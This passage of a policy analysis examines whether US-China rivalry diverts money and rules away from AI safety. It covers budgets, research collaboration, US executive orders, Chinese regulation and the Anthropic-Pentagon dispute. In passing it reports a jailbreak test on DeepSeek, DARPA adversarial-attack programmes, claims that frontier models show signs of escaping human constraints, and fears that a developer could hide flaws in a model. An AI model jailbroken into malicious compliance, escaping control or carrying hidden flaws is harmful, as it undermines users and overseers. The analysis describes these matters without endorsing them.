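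Even an exact ratio of military to safety spending would not show whether one displaces the other. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had about 21 times CAISI's budget in 2026 and would have 1,950 times as much under the 2027 requests. The ratio would grow 95-fold even though CAISI's budget would rise by 155%. Thousands of aircraft cost more than the scientists and computing time that a testing institute mostly pays for. If Congress rejected the whole drone plan, the ratio would fall sharply even if CAISI's budget did not increase.

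The ratio is better evidence of a government's priorities than of displacement. A government that worried equally about losing a war and losing control of AI would probably spend more than $28 million on the second problem. But a government that spends this little on safety might have spent just as little without a rival, so evidence of displacement has to come from the choices officials make when money runs short.

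### Where the money would otherwise have gone

The Pentagon has said it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems if the $350 billion package failed (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Military AI therefore competes most directly with other weapons for funding.

Congress also keeps the two budgets apart. Different subcommittees write the defence bill and the bill that funds NIST, so money saved on drones doesn't automatically go to CAISI. Any competition between them happens when the president and party leaders set totals for defence and for everything else. Displacement is most plausible at that stage, since the 2027 request combined a huge military increase with cuts to civilian programmes.

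NIST's overall budget provides a comparison for CAISI's. Excluding congressional earmarks, the administration proposed reducing NIST's funding from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, a 28% cut. More than half of the cut came from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers. The same request included a large increase for CAISI, so the administration favoured it over other parts of NIST. A House committee restored the manufacturing programme but gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration had requested.

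Other civilian work that bears on AI safety did worse. The 2027 proposal would cut about $707 million from the agency that defends civilian computer networks, while increasing funding for AI, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). The National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, would fall from $8.75 billion to about $4.0 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The foundation has funded academic safety research directly, including a $20 million programme on safe learning systems that it ran with the charity Open Philanthropy.

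A cut of that size could do far more damage to safety research than anything that happens at CAISI. But it would save only about $4.75 billion, roughly 1% of the proposed $446 billion rise in national security spending, so the military build-up hardly explains the cut. The administration had asked for a similar cut the year before, and Congress refused. The administration also promised $5 billion for using AI in scientific research, even though total federal research funding was set to decline (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Civilian uses of AI may therefore be competing with safety research for funding at least as directly as weapons are.

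None of these sums was final in early December. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against research cuts, describes both the funding levels and the protections for research agencies as unsettled. The timing test will need at least another year or two of enacted budgets.

### Safety's share of AI research

Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory found in *The State of Global AI Safety Research* (2024) that the annual number of AI safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, but that safety still made up only about 2% of AI research articles. Authors at American institutions contributed to about 40% of the safety articles and authors at Chinese institutions to about 12%.

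Relations between the two countries deteriorated sharply in those years, so rivalry didn't stop the field from growing. Later counts also show growth. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, compared with his earlier estimate of 400 for 2022. In China, the consultancy Concordia AI found that the number of frontier AI safety papers rose from about 11 a month to about 26 between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

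All of these counts depend on the definition of "safety". One database might include an article on making image recognition more reliable, while another might not. The field also started so small that rapid growth was easy, and it might have grown faster if geopolitical tensions had been lower. But companies and charities pay for much of this work, which protects it from changes in government budgets. Anyone claiming that military AI has displaced safety research as a whole would have to explain why the field more than doubled in three years.

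A clearer fall occurred inside the Pentagon in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of weapons, including those that use AI, from 94 people to 46. He expected to save about $300 million a year and said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The timing fits displacement, since the military was then pushing to adopt AI faster. But a department with a budget of nearly a trillion dollars could easily have afforded those staff. The decision makes more sense as a choice to put speed ahead of testing, which is the second of the common argument's four claims.

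### American and Chinese researchers working together

Joint work faces obstacles that money can't remove. The main American restrictions came in stages:

- From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative pursued suspected spying and trade-secret theft. It brought cases against several university scientists over undisclosed ties to China.
- In May 2020, a presidential proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military.
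- In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This did not ban joint papers, but it made it harder for Chinese researchers to study the largest models.
- In December 2024, the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation for five years but limited it to basic research and left out critical technologies such as AI.

The United States has sent mixed signals since then. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025 that the government would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, and three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. According to Bill Sponsor, a House version of the 2026 defence authorization law included a section extending limits on defence funding for basic research with certain academic institutions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities,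 for their part, had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

American and Chinese researchers have continued to work together on AI despite their countries' rivalry. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. Growth slowed to 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the lowest rate since 2010. The slowdown followed the China Initiative and the visa ban, but it also came during a pandemic that closed borders and cancelled conferences.

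More recent evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. *Wired* found that 134 of 4,497 papers there in 2024 (3.0%) involved both American and Chinese institutions, as did 141 of 5,290 in 2025 (2.7%). Two years of one conference can't establish a trend, and without data from before the main restrictions, these figures can't show whether the restrictions reduced collaboration, but they do show that it continued.

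Studies with comparison groups find more harm, though they don't isolate AI. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and Xiao, 2024) finds that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme between 2016 and 2019. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, which suggests they were still interested in studying abroad.

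Fear can deter scientists from joint work that is still legal. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 42% said they were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% said they would now avoid applying for them. Such a survey may attract people with grievances, so the percentages could be too high.

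Figures for joint American and Chinese work on AI safety are much scarcer, and the numbers are likely tiny. If safety made up 2% of the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025, there would have been about three. The true number could be several times higher, because safety is a popular subject there. But a change from five papers one year to three the next could easily be chance. A useful study would have to pool many conferences and years, then compare joint American and Chinese safety papers with their joint papers on other AI topics and with safety papers that Americans wrote with Europeans. If rivalry specifically blocks cooperation on safety, the American and Chinese safety papers should have fallen behind both groups.

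A low number of joint papers by American and Chinese researchers would not prove that restrictions were responsible. In a 2024 study of more than five million AI papers, Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues found that collaboration between the two countries had always been relatively rare, although joint papers had more impact than those either country produced alone.

### Safety work that rivalry pays for

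Armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable AI. A drone that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy endangers the side that launched it, and an opponent can feed a system misleading images. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded work on this problem through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme. Its researchers built tools for attacking AI systems and testing their defences, then released many of them publicly. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, trains teams to attack battlefield AI to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

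The defence authorization law for 2026 sets up groups to develop frameworks and standards for military AI and directs the Pentagon to create at least one institute for AI research on national security, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. The institute could work mostly on capabilities. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request promises resources for evaluating AI tools and testing autonomous systems, but the description of this work includes no dollar amount, and one of its stated aims is faster delivery.

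Rivalry has also helped civilian institutes win money, perhaps more than an appeal to safety alone would have raised. NIST justified CAISI's proposed funding increase partly by appealing to America's "dominance over foreign competitors". The new work would include studying advanced Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, as well as cyber, chemical and biological threats. Members of Congress who asked for full funding of NIST's AI testing similarly argued that it was critical to keeping America's technological edge.

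This money usually funds safety work that serves one side. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The finding was useful safety research that DeepSeek's engineers could read, but it also served as a warning to customers not to buy Chinese AI. NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for CAISI, which include tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, but not joint testing with China.

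Rivalry can therefore increase safety work overall while blocking cooperative safety work. A robustness tool that DARPA publishes can help Chinese developers without any agreement between Beijing and Washington. But a joint test of a dangerous capability requires visas, permission to share results and officials willing to defend the meeting, none of which more money for CAISI would provide.

The available evidence mostly counts against the claim that military AI spending has taken money from safety institutes. Restrictions on joint research provide stronger support for the displacement argument, because they reduce the number of people who can cooperate even if budgets grow.

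### What the public figures leave out

The most dangerous military projects may be the hardest to see. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", but only people with security clearance can get further details. Some of that money could pay for safety testing, or for systems that nobody outside the military has tested. Intelligence agencies also buy AI through secret budgets.

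Even when a budget is public, it can be hard to classify spending as military AI or safety work. The same computing centre can train a targeting system one week and test it for errors the next. Under NATO's loose definition of security-related spending, a government could perhaps count a civilian AI security institute towards its spending target. Safety work would then be recorded as part of the build-up it was supposed to be competing with.

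Money can also be budgeted in one year and committed in another. The Pentagon counted $113.3 billion from a law passed in July 2025 as part of its 2026 request, although it can commit the money until 2029 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Annual totals could therefore show a sharp rise followed by a sharp fall even if the work carried on steadily.

The largest gap in the data is at the companies that build frontier models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. These companies rarely publish what they spend on safety or how much computing time their safety teams receive. A laboratory could move ten researchers from studying loss of control to a defence contract without changing any public budget. If companies published annual figures for safety staff, safety teams' computing time and defence revenue, researchers could check whether defence work was displacing safety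 work.

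## Tracing the effect of rivalry on government decisions about AI

Governments also affect AI safety through the rules they write. Officials usually give a reason when they change a rule, and American officials often cite China. Judging whether China was the reason requires asking what else would have led them to the same decision.

### How to grade a decision

Four questions apply to each case:

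1. What did the government decide, and did the decision weaken a safety requirement?
2. What reason did officials give at the time?
3. Did the rivalry come first, and had it recently become worse?
4. Would commercial lobbying, ideology or domestic politics have produced the same decision anyway?

A case is strong evidence that rivalry reduced safety if the decision-makers openly accepted more risk because of a rival and other explanations leave much of the decision unexplained. It is partial evidence if rivalry played a visible part but another explanation accounts for the decision about as well. It is weak evidence if another explanation is sufficient by itself, or if safety did not clearly suffer.

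The question about timing is of limited use because the rivalry came before every decision discussed here. Abiri notes that Xi Jinping was already telling the Politburo in October 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. A constant rivalry can't explain why a policy changed, so the most informative cases are those where a government reversed itself within weeks, or where two sets of leaders faced the same rival and chose differently.

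### The Pentagon's order to move faster

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memo that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the department had to accept that the dangers of going too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memo does not define alignment. If Hegseth meant what AI researchers mean, he was accepting that troops would use systems that might not do what their commanders intended. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and the surrounding lines are about learning quickly and shortening development cycles. The sentence is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Three of the memo's instructions are clearer:

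- **Deployment within 30 days.** The department's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Suppliers' ability to do this becomes a main criterion for buying from them. Military testers would have at most a month with the released version, although companies run their own tests before release.
- **A board to remove barriers.** The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Congress requires operational tests before full production of a major weapon, and the board can't waive those. But much of the military's AI safety policy, including a 2023 directive on reviewing autonomous weapons, is the department's own and has no such protection.
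- **"Any lawful use".** Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services had to include this phrase, which stops a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows. It became central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Hegseth also wanted officials to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and to base later funding mainly on how much people used a system and how it affected missions. He asked for no separate measure of how often systems fail. In a speech at SpaceX, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

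Ideology explains part of the memo, such as its ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'". So does admiration for business, since Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told the department to match the speed of private AI companies, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. Lobbying explains less, because suppliers are unlikely to have asked for a clause that overrides their own terms. The memo is strong evidence that rivalry mattered, because Hegseth justified accepting more risk by citing the race with America's adversaries.

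The memo still doesn't show that rivalry was enough by itself. The same department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, during Trump's first term, and updated its rules on autonomous weapons in 2023, when China was already its main competitor. Its leaders at those times thought careful testing would help them compete. The memo is also an instruction, so it can't show which tests staff later shortened. In an essay published eleven days after it, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warned that pressure to adopt AI quickly can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation, but they gave no example.

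### Clearing away civilian rules

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to find and undo what remained of Biden's policy. The order, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, made it American policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance".

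That phrase suggests rivalry, but the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform's passage on AI did not mention China. Trump would very probably have revoked the order without a Chinese competitor, so this case is weak evidence that rivalry drove the decision.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly supports the argument that states put conflict before welfare. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the three officials who introduced it, wrote that the AI race "is America's to win". The plan directed agencies to remove rules that held AI back, but it also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. The race was therefore a reason for some safety work too.

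The campaign against state AI laws is weaker evidence that rivalry drives government decisions than its slogans suggest. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). That law covers decisions such as hiring and lending, which have little to do with who builds the most powerful model.

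Google had asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and any company would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, wherever its competitors were based. The idea also attracted some Democrats, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. New York passed a law on frontier models, and so did California, where most of the leading American developers are based, even though legislators in both states had heard the same warnings about China.

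### An order withdrawn and revived in twelve days

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company limited its release. Officials drafted an order under which developers could let national security agencies test their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated their support. The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand.

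Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). There are at least three other accounts of why he changed his mind:

- Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports calls to the president from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the testing scheme.
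- A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, said Trump "just hates regulation".
- People who spoke to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend.

Trump signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

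China's position hardly changed in those twelve days, so rivalry can't explain both the cancellation and the signing. The phone calls explain the timing better. But on those calls Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead, and Trump repeated the point about China in public. The lobbyists chose to argue from rivalry, and the argument seems to have persuaded Trump. The case therefore only partly supports the claim that rivalry shaped the decision. The shorter window is the part of the outcome that best fits a fear of losing time.

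Fear of foreign and criminal hackers also led to the order itself. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds. The administration was in effect licensing one model, although it opposed licensing on principle.

The rules that followed were vague or voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reported that officials finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September. Senators were then negotiating a tougher bill, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

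On 29 September Trump announced an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that promises "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The document mentions possible future laws but leaves the companies to police themselves.

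Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures at home, which pushed an administration that disliked regulation towards more oversight while the rivalry continued. It is harder to say why the administration stopped at a voluntary pact. Voters were probably not the obstacle, since 87% of Republican voters in a May poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. Trump's wish for American dominance, his dislike of regulation and the companies' influence all weighed against binding rules, so this is another partial case.

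### Renamed institutes and unsigned declarations

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. His reason was ideological, and nearly the opposite of claiming that the rivalry required the change. The centre continued to test models and took on more work comparing American systems with foreign ones. The new name is therefore weak evidence that rivalry reduced safety.

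Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on crime and threats to national security, and to leave questions of bias and free speech to others. Its work on dangerous capabilities continued. The government's failure to pass the AI law it had promised matters more. Chatham House, a London research institute, says the government concentrated on attracting American investment and bringing its business environment closer to that of the United States. Ministers wanted closer ties with an ally and economic growth. Rivalry with China may have influenced London indirectly if it led Washington to deregulate, but the direct evidence is weak.

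Three days before the British renaming, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and warned Europeans against partnering with authoritarian regimes. The American refusal is only partial evidence of the effect of rivalry, since Vance also objected to regulation. Britain said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little to address national security.

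A year later in Delhi, the United States and China both signed a non-binding summit declaration. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI, and he objected to bureaucracy and central control. The United States also declined to back the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which China and Britain supported, and gave no detailed public reason.

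If rivalry alone had kept the United States away from these projects, China should have been equally reluctant. Beijing gave up little by signing, because none of the documents restricted what it could build. Chatham House's explanation for the American position is that the United States has little reason to accept limits from anyone else, since it is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by itself if it chooses. That would still be true if the rivalry ended.

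### The EU's military exemption

The EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in any large economy, does not apply to systems built or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its requirements on risk management and human oversight therefore do not cover a system that an army buys to choose targets, but they would apply if the police later used the same system for ordinary law enforcement.

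The EU AI Act's exemption for military and national security uses is weak evidence that governments sacrificed safety to military competition, because EU law offers a simpler explanation. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Act gives this as a reason for the exemption, adding that international law is a better framework for military AI. The European Commission's first draft already excluded military systems in April 2021, ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Governments later widened the exemption to cover national security, and several wanted freedom for their police and intelligence services as much as for their armies. The exemption still leaves some of the most dangerous uses of AI outside the Act.

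Competition affected the civilian part of the Act more clearly. According to Chatham House, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, because they worried about competitiveness. Each country had a promising young AI company to protect, and the competitors they feared most were American. Fear of falling behind can therefore weaken safety rules even when the competitors are military allies, and ending the rivalry with China would not remove that fear.

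### What Beijing has tightened and relaxed

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chinese regulators published strict draft rules for AI systems that generate text and images. According to Abiri, the final version, issued that July, dropped a general requirement for licensing before release and a requirement for truthful output that developers could not realistically meet. Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over Western ones.

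The timing fits a fear of falling behind, but China's economy was also weak after the pandemic, and the government was already ending a crackdown on its internet companies that had frightened investors. The case therefore only partly supports the argument. Regulators also kept the rules requiring developers to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Beijing was willing to slow its companies down to protect the Party's control over what people read, so rivalry did not override every risk it cared about.

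Chinese military purchasing is only partly public. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University examined more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. They found many private companies and universities among the suppliers, alongside state-owned arms makers. The notices show that the army wants AI and will buy it from a wide range of suppliers, but they are weak evidence of reduced safety because they don't show whether anyone cut testing. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick found Chinese defence experts worrying in their own journals that AI systems were not yet trustworthy enough for war.

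Two developments in November 2026 point towards more caution in China. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), published by the Chinese news site ifeng, reported that on 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems throughout their life. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

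Since the rivalry had not eased, both developments count against the claim that it always weakens rules, but they are still only words. The Chinese government put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025. The essay may also serve China's wish to lead global governance of AI while Washington rejects such governance. A binding rule that delayed the release of a Chinese model over concerns about loss of control would be much better evidence.

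### Whether Beijing is racing for general AI

Americans who argue for developing AI quickly usually assume that China's leaders are trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Scholars disagree about whether this assumption is correct.

Those who doubt that Beijing expects one decisive AI breakthrough point to its stated priorities. The official account of a 2025 Politburo session on AI had a title calling on officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications". The government's "AI Plus" plan of the same year set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services, including the use of AI agents and smart devices in 70% of key areas by 2027. A government expecting such a breakthrough would probably focus more on the largest models.

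Those who think China is racing can cite the founder of DeepSeek, who has said that AGI is the goal, and the head of Alibaba, who has spoken of superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo also called for attention to what is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence", although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, which already exists. China's emphasis on applications may reflect a shortage of advanced chips more than a lack of ambition.

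Total spending on AI doesn't show whether China is racing to build AGI. Chatham House puts Chinese AI investment in 2025 at a projected $98 billion and private American investment at $110 billion, but neither figure separates spending on AGI from spending on factory robots. Better evidence would be how much scarce computing power the state reserves for its largest training runs, and whether it lets companies skip safety assessments to complete them. Present evidence suggests that Chinese leaders want to avoid dependence on American AI and to use the technology widely. An all-out state race for AGI is possible but unproven. The *Qiushi* essay is inconclusive because leaders who believe in an intelligence explosion could want either to prevent one or to achieve it first.

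### Whether the race is a pretext

Notes that Zuckerberg prepared for a Senate hearing in 2018 lend some support to Abiri's charge that companies and politicians invoke the race because it suits them. If senators suggested breaking up Facebook, he planned to warn that this would strengthen Chinese companies. He prepared this argument years before ChatGPT, to defend the size of a social network.

People have also cited the race with China to ask for more oversight. In 2025, Anthropic told the White House that China's progress meant federal agencies needed to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly. Since people cite the race when asking for both more and fewer rules, we can't tell from that alone what they want or why.

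Abiri also asks whether weaker rules would bring security even if everyone were sincere. That would require America's lead to last, rules to slow innovation substantially, and the added speed to outweigh the lost protection. Abiri doubts all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country could give up lasting protections for a lead that disappears within a year. Clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and weak oversight would help terrorists and hostile states misuse American models.

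Supporters of speed reply that falling behind is a safety risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would "hand over its power" to adversaries who do not share American values. If a less careful country builds the most powerful AI first, American safety rules won't protect anyone from it. A country that is a year ahead can also spend some of that year testing.

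The reply is sound in principle, but its force depends on how much a rule slows a country down and how careless its rival is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 30% chance, and that America has a 70% chance of finishing first. The total risk is:

0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 19.5%

Now suppose a rule cuts the American risk to 5% but lowers America's chance of finishing first to 60%. The total risk falls to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 15%. The rule makes the world safer unless it reduces America's chance of finishing first below 42%. If the rival's AI is no more dangerous than an unregulated American one, the rule helps however much it slows America down, as long as America has some chance of finishing first. The calculation leaves out what a rival might do after winning, which is often what people who oppose slowing down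 fear most.

A testing period before release is unlikely to set American companies back much. Frazier and Rozenshtein call the original 90-day window a real burden, citing a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. But if every model came out 30 days late, American companies would be 30 days behind where they would otherwise have been, and the delay would not grow with each release. Engineers could also continue training the next model while officials tested the last one. A limit on training itself would slow them far more, so the warning about falling behind is a stronger argument against a pause than against the testing order that Trump withdrew in May.

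## Tracing the effect of rivalry on AI companies' decisions

Executives who drop a safeguard often blame competition. They may mean competition between countries or between companies, or a demand from a government that buys their models. The remedy depends on which it is. A treaty with China would do little to stop OpenAI and Google from competing for customers, and the Pentagon might still want full control over the software it pays for.

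Each pressure should leave different evidence:

- Rivalry between states should make a company change course after a Chinese advance, but not after a similar advance by an American competitor.
- Competition between companies should make it respond to whoever threatens to take its customers, investors or staff. For an American developer, that is usually another American developer.
- A government's demand should lead to changes that follow a negotiation or a threat, and that apply mainly to what the government buys.

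Geopolitical and commercial pressures can also combine. A defence ministry may make a demand because it fears a foreign rival, and a company may agree because it would otherwise lose the contract to a competitor.

### Anthropic's refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce its terms by technical means. Officials saw no security risk in the limits at the time. They gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting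 and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memo later required a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted assurances on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on safety grounds and to surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds.

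Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and cutting it off from military work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits.

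Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two laws: the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and a 2010 law that Congress passed because it feared that adversaries would sabotage military computer systems. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

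### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the older law on 27 August. The government had based its whole case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to models it had already delivered. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

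Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

The government also had a more reasonable argument than sabotage. In May its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in Washington that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An army that builds its systems around one model would be in trouble if the supplier later objected to another use. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) similarly faulted Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control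 over lawful uses.

The appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges thought the defence secretary should balance the risks of new technology. They had shown similar deference in April, when they refused to suspend the designation during an active military conflict.

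The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November 2026 that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon already has, because Anthropic still trains the next one. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but the tests could miss a deliberately hidden flaw.

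On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

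### What the penalty reveals

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he could buy elsewhere, as a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually can, but the penalty went much further than losing the Pentagon's business. Although Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, the company gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse. The dispute is therefore strong evidence that a government will punish a company for keeping limits on how its AI is used. Other suppliers now have reason not to ask for such limits, whichever court is right.

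The evidence about rivalry between states is weaker. In his January memo, Hegseth justified unrestricted use partly by citing a military race, but neither he nor Trump mentioned China or any other foreign rival in their posts of 27 February. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military and attacked its ideology. Even without a serious rival, a government might have wanted full control of its software, and this one would probably have resented the criticism.

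Competition between companies made the threat more credible. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", although he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had no comparable supplier.

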